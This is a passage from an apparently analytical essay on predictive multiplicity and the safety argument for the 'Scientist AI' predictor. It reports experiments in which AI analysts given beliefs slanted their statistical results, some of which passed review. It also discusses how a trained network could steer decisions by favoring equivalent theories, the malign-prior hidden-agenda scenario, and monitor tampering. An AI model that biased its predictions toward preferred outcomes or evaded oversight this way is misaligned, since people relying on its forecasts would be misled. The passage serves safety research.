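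Frohnapfel and colleagues also used a program that lists every small decision tree within a tolerance. A decision tree predicts by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. The tolerance, 0.05 on a score equal to accuracy minus a penalty for tree size, was wider than in the earlier study. On a version of the COMPAS data, more than two million trees qualified, with an ambiguity of 52%. Training 500 trees in the ordinary way gave 48%, so a modest sample can reveal most of the disagreement. It was important to train each tree on a different random sample of the data. In a simulation where half the cases were unpredictable by design, models trained on identical data behaved alike even on those cases.

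### Models that match in testing and diverge in use

A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that perform equally well in testing but behave differently in use. Even a network's random starting weights can determine which model the process produces. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) argues that underspecification makes good test results a weak reason for trusting a model. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) studies the same problem in fine-tuned language models and warns that the models can all agree on a wrong prediction.

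Later work also found that ordinary training produces only some of the possible models that perform equally well. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated a hospital with too few places in a care program for all the patients who qualified. They trained hundreds of models with nearly equal performance and used each one to select the patients with the highest predicted chance of qualifying. Two of these selections treated a given patient the same way about 95% of the time, compared with about 75% among all possible selections with the same number of qualified patients. Between 10% and 30% of qualified patients, depending on how the researchers produced the models, did not get a place under any model.

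How much the selections varied depended on the training method. In a setting where about a third of patients qualified and a quarter could get places, 997 models trained on different samples of the data made 997 different selections. When the researchers varied only the order of the data, 959 models made only 75 different selections. A network that deliberately searched for alternatives might find more than either method did. But it couldn't use all the freedom implied by the 75% figure, because identifying all the equally good selections requires knowing which patients really qualified.

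### Many analysts, one data set

People also disagree about what the same data show. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, describe a 2018 study by Silberzahn and colleagues in which 29 teams investigated whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. In 2022, Breznau and colleagues reported an experiment in which 73 teams studied whether immigration affects public support for social programs. The teams' 1,253 statistical models produced estimates ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive.

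These differences can arise without anyone making a mistake. Analysts have to choose which variables to measure, which observations to exclude and which other factors to control for, and the data often don't determine the best choice. Unlike with models in a Rashomon set, no one has shown that these analyses fit equally well, but informed people considered each of them a reasonable way to answer the question.

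It is less clear whether analysts' opinions influence their choices. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) reanalyzed the immigration experiment using data on 158 researchers in 71 teams, who had stated their views on immigration policy before they began. The working-paper version, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, reports that teams in favor of immigration found it had more positive effects on support for social programs, while teams opposed to it found more negative ones. One of the authors wrote in *City Journal* that the average effect of this bias was small but that the extremes stood out. Important choices included whether to measure the number of immigrants at one moment or their rate of arrival.

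Auspurg and Brüderl, in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, conclude that the association isn't robust. They reproduced the published numbers but found that the association depended on a coding error, which had excluded 80 data points from four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis. Bertran and colleagues also note that the original soccer and immigration studies found no strong association between analysts' beliefs and their results. The experiments therefore give good evidence that analysts have a lot of freedom, but only weak evidence that they use it to support their opinions.

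If the association is real, reviewers may be able to detect some of the bias. In the working paper, other participants gave lower ratings to the methods of teams with strong views for or against immigration.

### AI analysts

AI systems can now carry out the whole analysis, so researchers can repeat it thousands of times. The results vary even when the systems are not encouraged to favor a conclusion. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) tested six language models on a single task and found that two AI agents could reach different conclusions from the same data. Some of the variation came from small details, such as how a program sorted tied records, which affected which records it counted as first occurrences.

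AI analysts don't necessarily vary in the same way as people. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) compares the two on the soccer data, scoring how strongly each report supported the claim of bias. By this measure, 86% of AI analyses and 76% of the 29 human reports supported it. The AI scores formed two tight clusters, while the human scores were more evenly spread. The AI analysts may have drawn on memory of the original findings, which are well known. In pilot runs, Bertran and colleagues found some agents recalling published findings instead of analyzing the data.

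Bertran and colleagues then tested whether instructions could change the conclusions. They ran 4,946 analyses with four language models on three data sets: the soccer data, an experiment on AI assistance for programmers, and surveys about television news and political views. They fixed the quantity to estimate in advance but let the agents choose their own variables and statistical methods. They told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and explicitly encouraged others to search for an analysis that supported it. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis differed between these groups by 34 percentage points on the television data and 66 on the programming data. The share differed modestly between agents told that the hypothesis was plausible and agents told that it was implausible.

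Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that giving agents a belief could be enough to shift the estimates they reported. They gave agents opposing beliefs about one of four questions, such as whether coffee is good for health, and told all of them to analyze the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds, then chose one to report. On the immigration question, the average estimates of agents with opposing beliefs differed by 0.020, compared with 0.028 for human teams with opposing views. The human figure comes from the experiment that Auspurg and Brüderl reexamined, so the comparison may be less reliable than the difference between the agents. When the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real relationship between immigration and attitudes, the agents' average estimates still differed by 0.008.

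In the logs, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round. Their results diverged as they used earlier results to decide what to try next, and diverged further when they chose a model to report. For example, one agent took a small negative association as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. An agent with the opposite belief saw nearly the same association, attributed it to differences between countries, and added controls for them. The repeated search may explain why stated beliefs mattered more here than in Bertran and colleagues' experiment. Freedom to choose what to estimate is a less likely explanation, because Miao and colleagues found similar gaps when they specified in advance what to estimate.

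The two experiments show that a preference can influence the search and the final choice even when the agent isn't told to mislead. In both, the researchers supplied the beliefs or instructions, so the results don't show that an agent would develop such a preference by itself.

### What reviewers accepted

Most of Miao and colleagues' biased analyses passed review. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of 160 (86%) and accepted the two sides at similar rates. People with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields reviewed 40 of the analyses without knowing that an AI had produced them. Each analysis had three reviewers, and at least two of the three accepted 31 of the 40. The reviewers often disagreed with one another, so passing was an imprecise measure of quality. They also saw only a summary of the reported analysis, much as readers of a published paper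 would, so they couldn't see the 99 models the agent hadn't reported.

Bertran and colleagues' AI auditor could read the complete record of each run, including the code. It rejected 23% of analyses by agents with neutral instructions and 57% of those by agents with the strongest encouragement to find support. Access to the record may have helped, but these agents' instructions also invited bad practice, which might have made their faults easier to find. The agents' instructions shifted the conclusions even among the analyses that the auditor accepted.

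Miao and colleagues propose comparing a reported result with the results of many other reasonable analyses generated by AI agents. They calculate how often the agents' analyses give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. In the immigration study, 13.5% of the human analyses fell in the most extreme 5% of the distribution of the agents' results, which suggests that some analysts selected their results. It could also mean that people used reasonable methods that the agents rarely tried. The comparison depends on which analyses the agents generate, so a bias shared by all the agents would make a biased result look ordinary.

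## Whether training would produce a network that steers

Miao and colleagues gave their AI analysts the beliefs that slanted the results. Nobody gives a proposal network beliefs, so any preference it has among theories would have to come from its training. Training produces some preferences much more easily than others.

### Arbitrary and aimed bias

Suppose a health agency asks about 100 programs, each with a forward and a reverse theory like the supplement's, and favoring one theory over the other shifts each prediction by 0.06. A network has arbitrary bias if it picks which theory to favor on each question as if by tossing a coin. Its shifts partly cancel, and typically add up to about 0.6 in one direction or the other. A network has aimed bias if its choices across many questions push towards one outcome, such as getting programs approved. Its shifts all have the same sign and add up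 to 6. With 10,000 programs, the total would typically be about 6 for arbitrary bias and 600 for aimed bias.

Arbitrary bias can still do harm. Suppose the honest prediction for each of 100 programs is 0.65, and the agency blocks programs at 0.6 or above. Random preferences among theories would get about half of the programs approved, but these approvals would help one company as often as its rival. A network with aimed bias could get all 100 approved, or only those of one company.

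Training can easily produce arbitrary bias. It starts from random parameters, stops before it reaches the optimum, and may never penalize a network for omitting a theory, so some theories will probably get too much weight. Bias aimed at a particular outcome requires something that connects the network's choices on different questions to that outcome.

A reward could make this connection. If engineers kept whichever version of a network left users most satisfied, they would select for reassuring theories even if they never looked at the theories. Rewarding accuracy can have a similar effect if the network can influence what it predicts. LawZero gives the example of a World Cup player for Brazil who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. Bengio (2025) says in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on Scientist AI, that engineers must not train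 a predictor to reduce the errors it will make after its release. Otherwise, the predictor could gain by biasing its answers so that engineers give it more computing power. He would rule out training on anticipated errors as well as actual ones.

Aimed bias can also arise without such a reward. For example, training on medical texts that dwell on benefits could lead a network to make every drug look safer. This bias counts as aimed because its errors are all in the same direction, which is what matters to a patient.

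### Consequence-invariance

In *Safety from Honesty*, Bengio and colleagues informally require that nothing in the training process reward, penalize, rank or select a Predictor because of the consequences of releasing its answers. This requirement covers actual, predicted and desired consequences, and it also applies to choosing among saved versions of the network. The Predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. If people later observe what its answers caused, they can add those observations to the data for a new training run.

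The formal definition uses rearrangements of possible futures. Let $\sigma$ be a reversible rearrangement of all possible worlds that leaves the past unchanged and preserves the prior probability of every event. Write $\sigma y$ for the statement that $y$ becomes after the rearrangement. A predictor $Q$ is consequence-invariant if, for every such $\sigma$,

$$Q(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x)$$

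Let $\sigma Q$ be the predictor that answers each question as $Q$ answers the rearranged question. A training objective $J$ is consequence-invariant if $J(Q) = J(\sigma Q)$. A training process is consequence-invariant if it is as likely to turn $\sigma Q_{t-1}$ into $\sigma Q_t$ as to turn $Q_{t-1}$ into $Q_t$. Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior is invariant. They require invariance only of the objective and the training process, because a newly initialized network will almost certainly make lopsided errors. In the March overview, Fornasiere and colleagues also asked that the learned estimator itself be invariant.

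Bengio and colleagues illustrate the definition with a number that moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals the probability the predictor outputs for it, as long as that probability is between 1/4 and 3/4. Any prediction in that range is therefore correct, so a predictor could push the number towards 10 without ever being wrong. The mirror image of this world, with left and right exchanged, has the same prior probability. An invariant predictor that favours steps to the right at 3 must favour steps to the left equally at −3, so it can't push the number towards 10 from both positions. It can still push the number towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

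The definition doesn't restrict which theory a predictor favors. Bengio and colleagues include causal models among the variables of the past, which no rearrangement changes, so no rearrangement swaps the forward theory for the reverse theory. A predictor that gave the reverse theory 70% of the weight instead of 50%, but otherwise calculated perfectly, would be as invariant as the exact posterior. The proof that the posterior is invariant works for any weights on the theories, so only the training objective can correct them. Bengio and colleagues don't discuss this case, though they note that some badly calibrated predictors satisfy the definition.

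### The bound on dangerous predictors

Training that never rewards an outcome might still produce a dangerous predictor by chance, so Bengio and colleagues try to bound the probability of this. They consider a harm that one wrong answer is unlikely to cause, such as an AI system escaping human oversight. They call a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, after the guardrail has filtered them, would raise the log-odds of this harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with releasing nothing.

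They sort predictors into narrow bands by training loss. The rarity term, $R_{\text{shell}}$, is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. The enrichment term, $C_{\text{bad}}$, limits how many times larger training can make this fraction in any band. Let $\nu_t$ be the distribution of predictors after $t$ steps of training, and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of dangerous ones. Theorem 5.26 then follows from adding up the bands:

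$$\nu_t(\mathcal{A}) = \sum_B \nu_t(\mathcal{A} \mid B)\,\nu_t(B) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}$$

For example, suppose at most one predictor in a million is dangerous in any band, and training makes dangerous predictors at most 500 times as common. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most 1 in 2,000. If training could make them a million times as common, the bound would be 1, which rules out nothing. The bound holds at every training step, so it also applies if engineers stop early.

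The argument that training would rarely produce a seriously harmful network is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In his talk, Bengio compares making all of them by accident to winning at Go by chance. If only one move in a hundred is good enough and a player needs about a hundred such moves, random play succeeds with probability $10^{-200}$. *Safety from Honesty* gives a similar example, with the Predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot cause severe harm, the Predictor must wrongly approve 100 risky replies to each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is $10^{-20000}$. Bengio and colleagues say these figures are only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

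They expect little enrichment because training has no signal that directly selects for dangerous predictors. Any increase would have to come from an accidental correlation between danger and something training responds to, such as the size of the network's errors or the shape of the loss landscape around it. They suggest testing whether such features predict danger among predictors with similar loss. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives an earlier reason for optimism, which is that prediction is a simple objective, so a trained network is more likely to adopt it as intended than most other objectives.

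Bengio and colleagues also offer a weaker result that doesn't assume that enrichment is limited. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the exact posterior, so it will eventually be safe if a system using the exact posterior would be. This result doesn't show that a network still far from the posterior is safe.

### What the bound assumes and excludes

The proof itself needs little more than a finite enrichment term. The safety case built on it needs several further assumptions:

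- The exact posterior is the only minimum of the training objective.
- The objective and the training process are consequence-invariant.
- Training gives at least a minimum share of its weight to questions about harm.
- Dangerous predictors are so rare in every band, and training enriches them so little, that the product of the two terms is small.
- A guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total risk acceptable over the whole deployment, even though many small risks can add up.
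- The prior and the data serve only to learn about the world.

Nobody can calculate either term directly. Bengio and colleagues propose searching for dangerous predictors within a band, which could show that they are too common but not prove that they are rare. LawZero's July announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The claim in LawZero's plain-language account that this training "does not produce a schemer" is stronger than the theorem supports.

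The argument does not cover misuse, adversarial questions, agentic systems built around the Predictor, or deployments in which several Predictors interact. It also does not cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, so it excludes most harm from arbitrary bias.

Two further exclusions matter more for equivalent theories. Someone might engineer the prior, or an adversary might select the data, so that the posterior itself steers people towards harm. Bengio and colleagues think such data would be difficult to select and very unlikely to arise by accident. Engineering the prior seems easier, because the prior alone determines the shares of equivalent theories. For example, someone could get the supplement program approved by choosing a language in which the forward theory is two bits longer than the reverse theory. A Predictor that followed this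 prior would not count as dangerous under the theorem, because the theorem's definition of danger uses the posterior's own estimate of harm.

Leaving out some of the data can have a similar effect even if every record provided is true. Suppose some records would have ruled out the reverse theory. Withholding them lowers the prediction from 0.8 to 0.65, and a prior that slightly favors the reverse theory can then lower it below the threshold.

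### When favoring a theory costs little or nothing

The objective penalizes any bias between equivalent theories, since only the exact posterior has zero loss, but the penalty may be small. Suppose the loss is the average squared error, and the two theories disagree on 1% of the training questions. A network that predicts 0.59 instead of 0.65 on those questions adds 0.000036 to its loss. Ordinary errors of 0.05 on every question would add 0.0025, about 70 times as much. The network could therefore remove or reverse the bias with almost no effect on its loss.

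Giving more weight to questions about harm would raise the penalty, but only if the right answers can be computed during training. There are no records of what happens when everyone takes the supplement, so the correct answer of 0.65 has to come from averaging the two theories. If the forward theory is never proposed, training will compare the network's answer with 0.5, and an answer of 0.5 will receive no penalty.

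One of the constructions that Bengio and colleagues suggest could make this problem worse. It splits the objective in two:

$$J(Q) = J_{\text{past}}(Q_{\text{past}}; D_n) + J_{\text{future}}(Q_{\text{future}}; \text{sg}(Q_{\text{past}}))$$

The first term trains the network's beliefs about what explains the data, $D_n$. The second trains it to predict the future from those beliefs. The operator sg, for "stop-gradient", prevents the second term from changing the beliefs, so training can't select an explanation because of its consequences. It also prevents errors in predicting the future from correcting an explanation. If the first term leaves the reverse theory with 70% of the weight, the second trains the network to predict 0.59 as if that were the right answer. Adding more questions about future harm wouldn't correct this.

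When training for accuracy doesn't oppose a bias, safety depends on dangerous predictors being rare and on training not favouring particular outcomes. The examples of rarity are less convincing here, because rarity depends on the number of independent causes behind the errors. There may be far fewer causes than errors, since one theory can affect thousands of answers. Suppose only one theory of how people become dependent on a chatbot predicts that its replies will do harm. A guardrail that never considers this theory might approve all 10,000 risky replies. If one predictor in a hundred has this gap, the dangerous fraction is 1 in 100, whereas 10,000 independent errors at the same rate would make it $10^{-20000}$. If the errors required ten independent gaps, it would be $10^{-20}$.

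Bengio and colleagues allow for something like this in an appendix. They define a harm's coordination dimension as the number of independent deviations it requires, and expect the dangerous set to be tiny because a predictor can deviate in about as many directions as there are questions. They concede that the estimate "can collapse if harm-relevant deviations align with high-volume flat directions". Flat directions are changes to the predictor that hardly affect its loss. They do not say whether shifting weight between equivalent theories is such a change, but the small penalty calculated above suggests that it can be.

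Ordinary features of training could also increase the number of dangerous predictors. Suppose theories of delayed harm tend to be longer than theories of safety, as the accumulation theory was in the liver example. A network that learns short theories first may then underestimate delayed harm for every drug partway through training, by more than the prior justifies. Training could therefore produce an aimed bias without any signal about outcomes.

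These considerations suggest that consequence-invariant training would often leave a network with arbitrary biases, and could leave it with biases that lean the same way because they share a cause. They give no reason to expect the network to work out, for each question, which theory would bring about an outcome it prefers. Training never rewards the network for outcomes, which is real evidence that it would not do this.

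### Whether the bound covers the Explainer

The theorem covers the Explainer's influence on answers, because $Q$ includes any average over the Explainer's statements. A Predictor whose answers are dangerous only because of its Explainer therefore still counts as dangerous. But the rarity and enrichment assumptions must then hold for both networks together. Bengio and colleagues argue for these assumptions mainly from the Predictor's objective, and they don't specify the Explainer's.

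The ban on rewarding consequences applies to the process that trains $Q$. If $Q$ includes the Explainer, the ban should cover the Explainer's training too, but Bengio and colleagues don't say so. They come closest when discussing tools, where they say that success for any learned component that selects tool calls should mean improving the training objective, not achieving effects in the world. However, in the March overview, Fornasiere and colleagues require neutrality only of the estimator, which suggests that the ban doesn't cover the Explainer.

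An engineer who followed the overview might train the generator on users' ratings of its explanations. If users preferred reassuring explanations, training would favor theories under which drugs are safe. The estimator's own training could satisfy the ban throughout, but its answers can still depend on which statements the generator produces, because the averaging rule doesn't correct for how often each topic comes up. The predictions would then become more reassuring, and the bias would be aimed because the ratings reward the same effect on every question.

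The 2025 version suggested training the Explainer to find short explanations that reduce uncertainty. This would avoid this problem because the training involves no signal about outcomes, though the Explainer could still favor reassuring topics by accident, as in the liver example. The optimism in *Conditioning Predictive Models* is also harder to extend to the Explainer, because choosing relevant statements is a more complex objective than predicting whether a statement is true.

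### Ten bits of hidden agenda

Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that ten extra bits of hidden agenda would divide a theory's prior by 1,024. They were responding to a concern that Paul Christiano raised in 2016. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, an essay that restates and expands on his argument, discusses a prior over all possible computer programs, in which shorter programs get more weight. Christiano worried that some short programs describe simple universes in which intelligent beings evolve. These beings might realize that someone is using the prior to make decisions. They could then make their universe produce correct predictions until a false one would serve their purposes.

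The ten-bit argument is weak against this scenario because the program has to specify only the laws of the beings' universe, not their goal. The goal appears when the program runs, so the ten extra bits that would be penalized may not exist.

Their other argument, about limited computation, is a better reply. The system tends to underrate theories that require a lot of computation, and simulating a universe and its inhabitants would require an enormous amount. Bengio and colleagues also argue that adding a hidden goal to a theory risks making its predictions worse, so the theory would have both a lower prior and a lower likelihood. They acknowledge that the threat needs more research.

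How much this reply helps depends on how much computation the beings would need to predict what the system will do. In *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, an online discussion, one participant says that the argument works only if using such a prior takes much more computing power than understanding it well enough to control it. Another replies that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency. If the beings had a much more efficient algorithm, a limit on computation might not exclude their theory.

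The penalty on extra bits doesn't apply to a preference held in the proposal network's weights. Suppose a second version of the reverse theory makes the same predictions but has ten extra bits that encode a hidden agenda. Giving this version its proper weight lowers the predicted illness rate only from 0.65 to 0.64993. A network that proposes the two ordinary theories in a 30/70 split lowers it to 0.59.

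The argument about computation applies to the network's weights to some extent. Bengio and colleagues say that any extra task, such as planning a takeover, would leave less capacity for accurate prediction. But omitting a theory requires no planning. A network that never learns the liver chemistry behind the accumulation theory has more capacity for other questions, so limited capacity may even make the omission more likely. Choosing omissions to serve a goal would take more work if the network had to determine which theory helps on each question, but almost none if it followed a crude rule, such as leaving out theories of delayed harm.

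## Ways to remove or limit the choice

Training may not remove every preference among equivalent theories, but designers can build the rest of the system so that such a preference matters less. We can test each remedy on the supplement example, where the honest prediction is 0.65 and the agency blocks the program if the prediction is 0.6 or higher. The prediction falls to 0.59 if the network proposes the forward theory (the supplement causes the illness) only 30% of the time, and to 0.5 if it never proposes that theory.

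### Fixing the weights in advance

One remedy is to let the network propose theories but not weight them. A separate program gives each theory a weight that people chose beforehand, regardless of how often the network proposes it. If the two theories have equal weights, the network's 30/70 split no longer affects the prediction, which is 0.65.

People could justify equal weights by symmetry, but the argument depends on what they treat as interchangeable. Half the population takes the supplement and half is ill, so exchanging the two variables turns one theory into the other. But when the agency's records included doctor visits, treating all the equivalent graphs as interchangeable gave the claim that the supplement causes illness a weight of one third instead of one half.

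Weighting by description length works for theories that have no such symmetry, but someone has to choose the language the descriptions are written in. *Safety from Honesty* calls for a broad, neutral prior and allows theories in natural language, mathematics and computer code, which leaves many ways to measure length. If two theories differ in length by one bit, the shorter one gets twice the weight.

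A standard theorem limits how much the choice of language can affect the theories' priors. For any two general-purpose programming languages, there is a constant $c$ such that the length of any theory's shortest description differs by at most $c$ bits between them. Changing the language can therefore change the ratio of two theories' priors by a factor of at most $2^{2c}$, which is about a million if $c$ is 10. Enough data will overcome such a factor if the theories predict different data, but no amount will if they are equivalent, because they then give the data the same probability.

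Designers could choose the language before they know which questions people will ask. The choice would still favor some theories, but nobody could have aimed it at a particular decision. Designers could also check whether a decision depends on the language. The agency's decision does, because it blocks the program in any language where the two theories' lengths differ by at most one bit, but a two-bit difference can lead it to approve the program.

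Fixed weights also require the program to recognize when two sentences state the same theory. Otherwise, a network could add weight to a theory by wording it in several ways. Bengio and colleagues allow several programs that implement the same causal model to be true at once, so different wordings need not be treated as competing theories. But they note that program equivalence can be subtle and that the system will have to learn it. The program could also merge theories that differ. The forward and reverse theories give the same predictions for every passive record, so a program that compared only those records would merge them and lose their different predictions about the supplement program. Theories should count as the same only if they also give the same predictions about the effects of actions.

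None of this restores a theory that the network never proposes. For causal graphs, a program could restore the missing theories. Chickering showed that reversing covered arrows one at a time leads from any graph in an equivalence class to all the others. Given only the reverse theory, the program would reverse its single arrow, recover the forward theory and return 0.65. The network would then need to find only one member of each class. Listing the rest can take a lot of computation, since a graph of ten variables with an arrow between every pair belongs to a class of about 3.6 million. The program also couldn't add a variable that the network had left out, such as frailty, or write the theory that a drug's by-products build up in the liver.

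### Reporting the whole range

The system could avoid weights by telling the agency that the illness rate under the program would be between 0.5 and 0.8. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, called partial identification, for questions that data answer only in part. The network's proportions no longer matter, because the range is the same for a 30/70 split as for an even one. But omitting a theory can still change the range. If the network never proposes the forward theory, the range shrinks to the single value 0.5, which the agency might mistake for certainty.

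Manski's bounds can also come directly from the data, without a list of theories. In the supplement example, 40% of the population takes the supplement and is ill. Assume that people who already take it would fare the same under the program as they do now. The program then changes things only for the other half of the population. If a share $u$ of that half would be ill after taking the supplement, the overall illness rate is

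$$0.4 + 0.5\,u$$

The forward theory implies $u$ is 0.8, and the reverse theory implies it is 0.2. If nothing is known about $u$, the rate can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9. This range covers theories that nobody has proposed and hidden causes such as frailty. A network can't change the range by choosing among theories.

The range is wide because half the population doesn't yet take the supplement, and more records of the same kind won't narrow it. The range includes the agency's threshold, so it doesn't settle the decision. In the liver example, nobody has taken the drug for ten years, so without further assumptions the range runs from 0% to 100%.

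Assumptions can narrow a range. If the agency assumes that the supplement never prevents the illness, $u$ is at least 0.2 and the range becomes 0.5 to 0.9. But each assumption excludes some theories, so whoever chooses the assumptions gains some of the influence the network had.

*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) describes a similar tool for models that fit about equally well, the "hacking intervals" of Coker, Rudin and King. A hacking interval is the range of a result over all the good models, so a researcher who reasonably chose any one of them would get a result inside it. If a network supplies the models, though, the interval covers only the results of the models it supplies.

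### Acting on the worst plausible theory

An agency that needs one number could use the top of the range, here 0.8, and block the program. Bengio and colleagues (2024) give two versions of this rule and prove a guarantee for each.

The first version selects the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. Given enough independent data, the true risk is no higher than the selected theory's prediction, but the proof of this bound doesn't cover equivalent theories. In the supplement example, equal weights give products of 0.40 for the forward theory and 0.25 for the reverse theory, so the rule selects the forward theory and returns its predicted harm of 0.8. If a network instead gives the theories weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the products are 0.24 and 0.35. The rule then selects the reverse theory and returns 0.5, which is less cautious than the ordinary weighted average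 of 0.59.

The second version allows equivalent theories and data that aren't independent. It ranks theories from most to least probable, and keeps theory $T_i$ if

$$P(T_i \mid D) \ge \alpha \sum_{j \le i} P(T_j \mid D)$$

where the sum includes $T_i$ and every theory ranked above it. The system then uses the highest risk that any of these theories predicts. Let $T^*$ be the true theory and $\delta$ the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta P(T^*)$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the true theory is never dropped, and the true risk never exceeds the system's estimate.

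The proof uses the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior. The expected value of this reciprocal after the next observation is never higher than its current value, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 5%. The true theory's posterior therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever falling to a twentieth of its prior.

With equal priors and a 5% chance of failure, $\alpha$ must be below 0.025. The rule then keeps both supplement theories and returns 0.8, even if their shares are split 30/70. To get the program approved, a network would have to reduce the forward theory's share below about 2.5%, whereas with ordinary averaging any share below a third is enough. But if the network omits the forward theory, the rule returns 0.5.

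The right value of $\alpha$ depends on the prior probability of the true theory, which nobody knows. If that prior is one in a million, $\alpha$ must be below 0.00000005, which is so low that the rule may keep many far-fetched theories. Bengio and colleagues warn that some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest a mentor could demonstrate safe behavior to the system.

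They also tested the rules in a simulated game. An agent chose one of ten options on each of up to 25 turns, and the rewards depended on a hidden pattern of ten yes-or-no values. A reward above a set limit caused an explosion that ended the game. They ran 10,000 games for each guardrail at each setting. When $\alpha$ was close to 0, the second rule blocked almost every option, so there were few explosions but also little reward. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, it blocked few options and explosions were frequent. With values in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the ordinary average. Because all 1,024 patterns were equally likely at the start, a 95% guarantee would require an $\alpha$ below 0.00005, which is at the cautious end of its range.

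The system must also search for the worst theory anew for each action it considers. Bengio and colleagues suggest training networks for this too, but say that finding the set of theories to keep is much harder than estimating the posterior. If the search misses the forward theory, the program looks as safe as if no harmful theory existed.

The rule also makes it easier to steer towards rejection, because a single alarming theory just above the cutoff can block an action. With averaging, that theory could raise the prediction only in proportion to its weight. A network could propose such theories for one company's products but not for its rival's.

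Keeping equivalent theories has a clear benefit if one predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when a monitoring system records harm. The two agree as long as the monitor works, so no data from that period can distinguish them. With a small enough $\alpha$, the rule is very likely to keep both. If the first theory counts tampering with the monitor as harm, the rule can block even the first attempt to tamper.

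For the guardrail in the 2026 version of Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues recommend a conservative threshold to allow for errors, instead of the worst-case rule. This blocks fewer harmless actions, but the proportions in which the network proposes theories again affect which actions are blocked.

### Pooling several samplers

Designers could also train several networks and pool their theories. If ten networks each have a 20% chance of omitting the forward theory and they fail independently, the chance that all ten omit it is about one in ten million. The pool then almost certainly contains both theories, and weighting them by their priors gives 0.65. Without this weighting, the result still depends on how often the networks propose each theory. If four networks omitted the forward theory and the other six sampled both evenly, the forward theory's share would be 30%, and the agency would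 approve the program.

Networks that learn from the same material may not fail independently. If there is a 5% chance that a shared cause makes all of them omit the theory, adding more networks can't reduce the risk below 5%. The cause might be text that hardly mentions the supplement's dangers, or an estimator that scores the forward theory too low for every network. Competition between the networks might not help either, since rival persuaders don't reliably correct one another.

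Younis and colleagues try to make the networks fail differently by dividing the search among them. A classifier gives network $k$ a share $f_k(x)$ of the reward for each object $x$, and the shares for each object add up to one. Network $k$ then trains on $R(x) f_k(x)$ instead of the full reward $R(x)$. To combine the networks, the system samples from each in proportion to $Z_k$, its estimate of its total reward. If every network trains perfectly, the probability of object $x$ is

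$$\sum_k \frac{Z_k}{\sum_j Z_j} \cdot \frac{R(x)\,f_k(x)}{Z_k} = \frac{R(x)}{\sum_j Z_j}$$

The shares add up to one and disappear, so the mixture is correct however the classifier divides the objects.

Suppose two networks split the reward for the supplement theories. The first receives 90% of the reward for the reverse theory and 10% for the forward theory, and the second receives the rest. If the first network never finds the forward theory, the mixture still proposes it 47% of the time. The prediction is then 0.64, and the agency blocks the program. If both networks miss the forward theory, the prediction is 0.5, and the problem doesn't show up in either network's loss on its own samples.

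Younis and colleagues tested whether real networks recombine this way by training four on a problem with 1,024 equally good solutions. Each network sampled a different part of the set, but their combined samples were almost uniform, with a relative entropy of only 0.00015 from the target. If a network sampled the supplement theories this accurately, it could shift the prediction by less than 0.003. This result is better evidence about proportions than a count of solutions found, but it comes from one set of networks on one artificial problem.

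On the plant-breeding problem, the method that found 39% of the best solutions also had the networks exchange samples, so that each could train on objects from its own region. Without this exchange, dividing the search did no better than training the networks independently. On a different problem with 64 networks, a round of training took 1.48 seconds with exchange and 0.71 seconds without any coordination, though Younis and colleagues attribute part of the difference to their software. They also held the total number of samples fixed, so each network got only 4,000 training steps when there were 64 networks, compared with 128,000 when there were two.

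Adding networks didn't help any method when the solutions were few and far apart, which is discouraging for finding theories that are hard to reach. The classifier learns from objects that the networks have already produced, so it can make the networks produce different objects but can't direct them to a theory that none of them has found. Younis and colleagues haven't tested the method on graphs or sequences, the forms that theories usually take.

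### Breaking ties without regard to consequences

Sometimes a system has to choose between predictions that would all be correct, because its answer affects what happens. Suppose the supplement program is voluntary and people are more likely to join if they expect others to. If the system forecasts that 20% will join, 20% do, and if it forecasts 70%, then 70% do. In *Safety from Honesty*, Bengio and colleagues express the condition for such a forecast $q$ as

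$$q = Q\big(y \mid x, \text{do}(\tilde{Q}(y \mid x) = q)\big)$$

where $\tilde{Q}$ is the answer that the system releases. The forecast must remain the Predictor's estimate once it takes the effect of releasing the forecast into account. Several values may satisfy this condition, or none.

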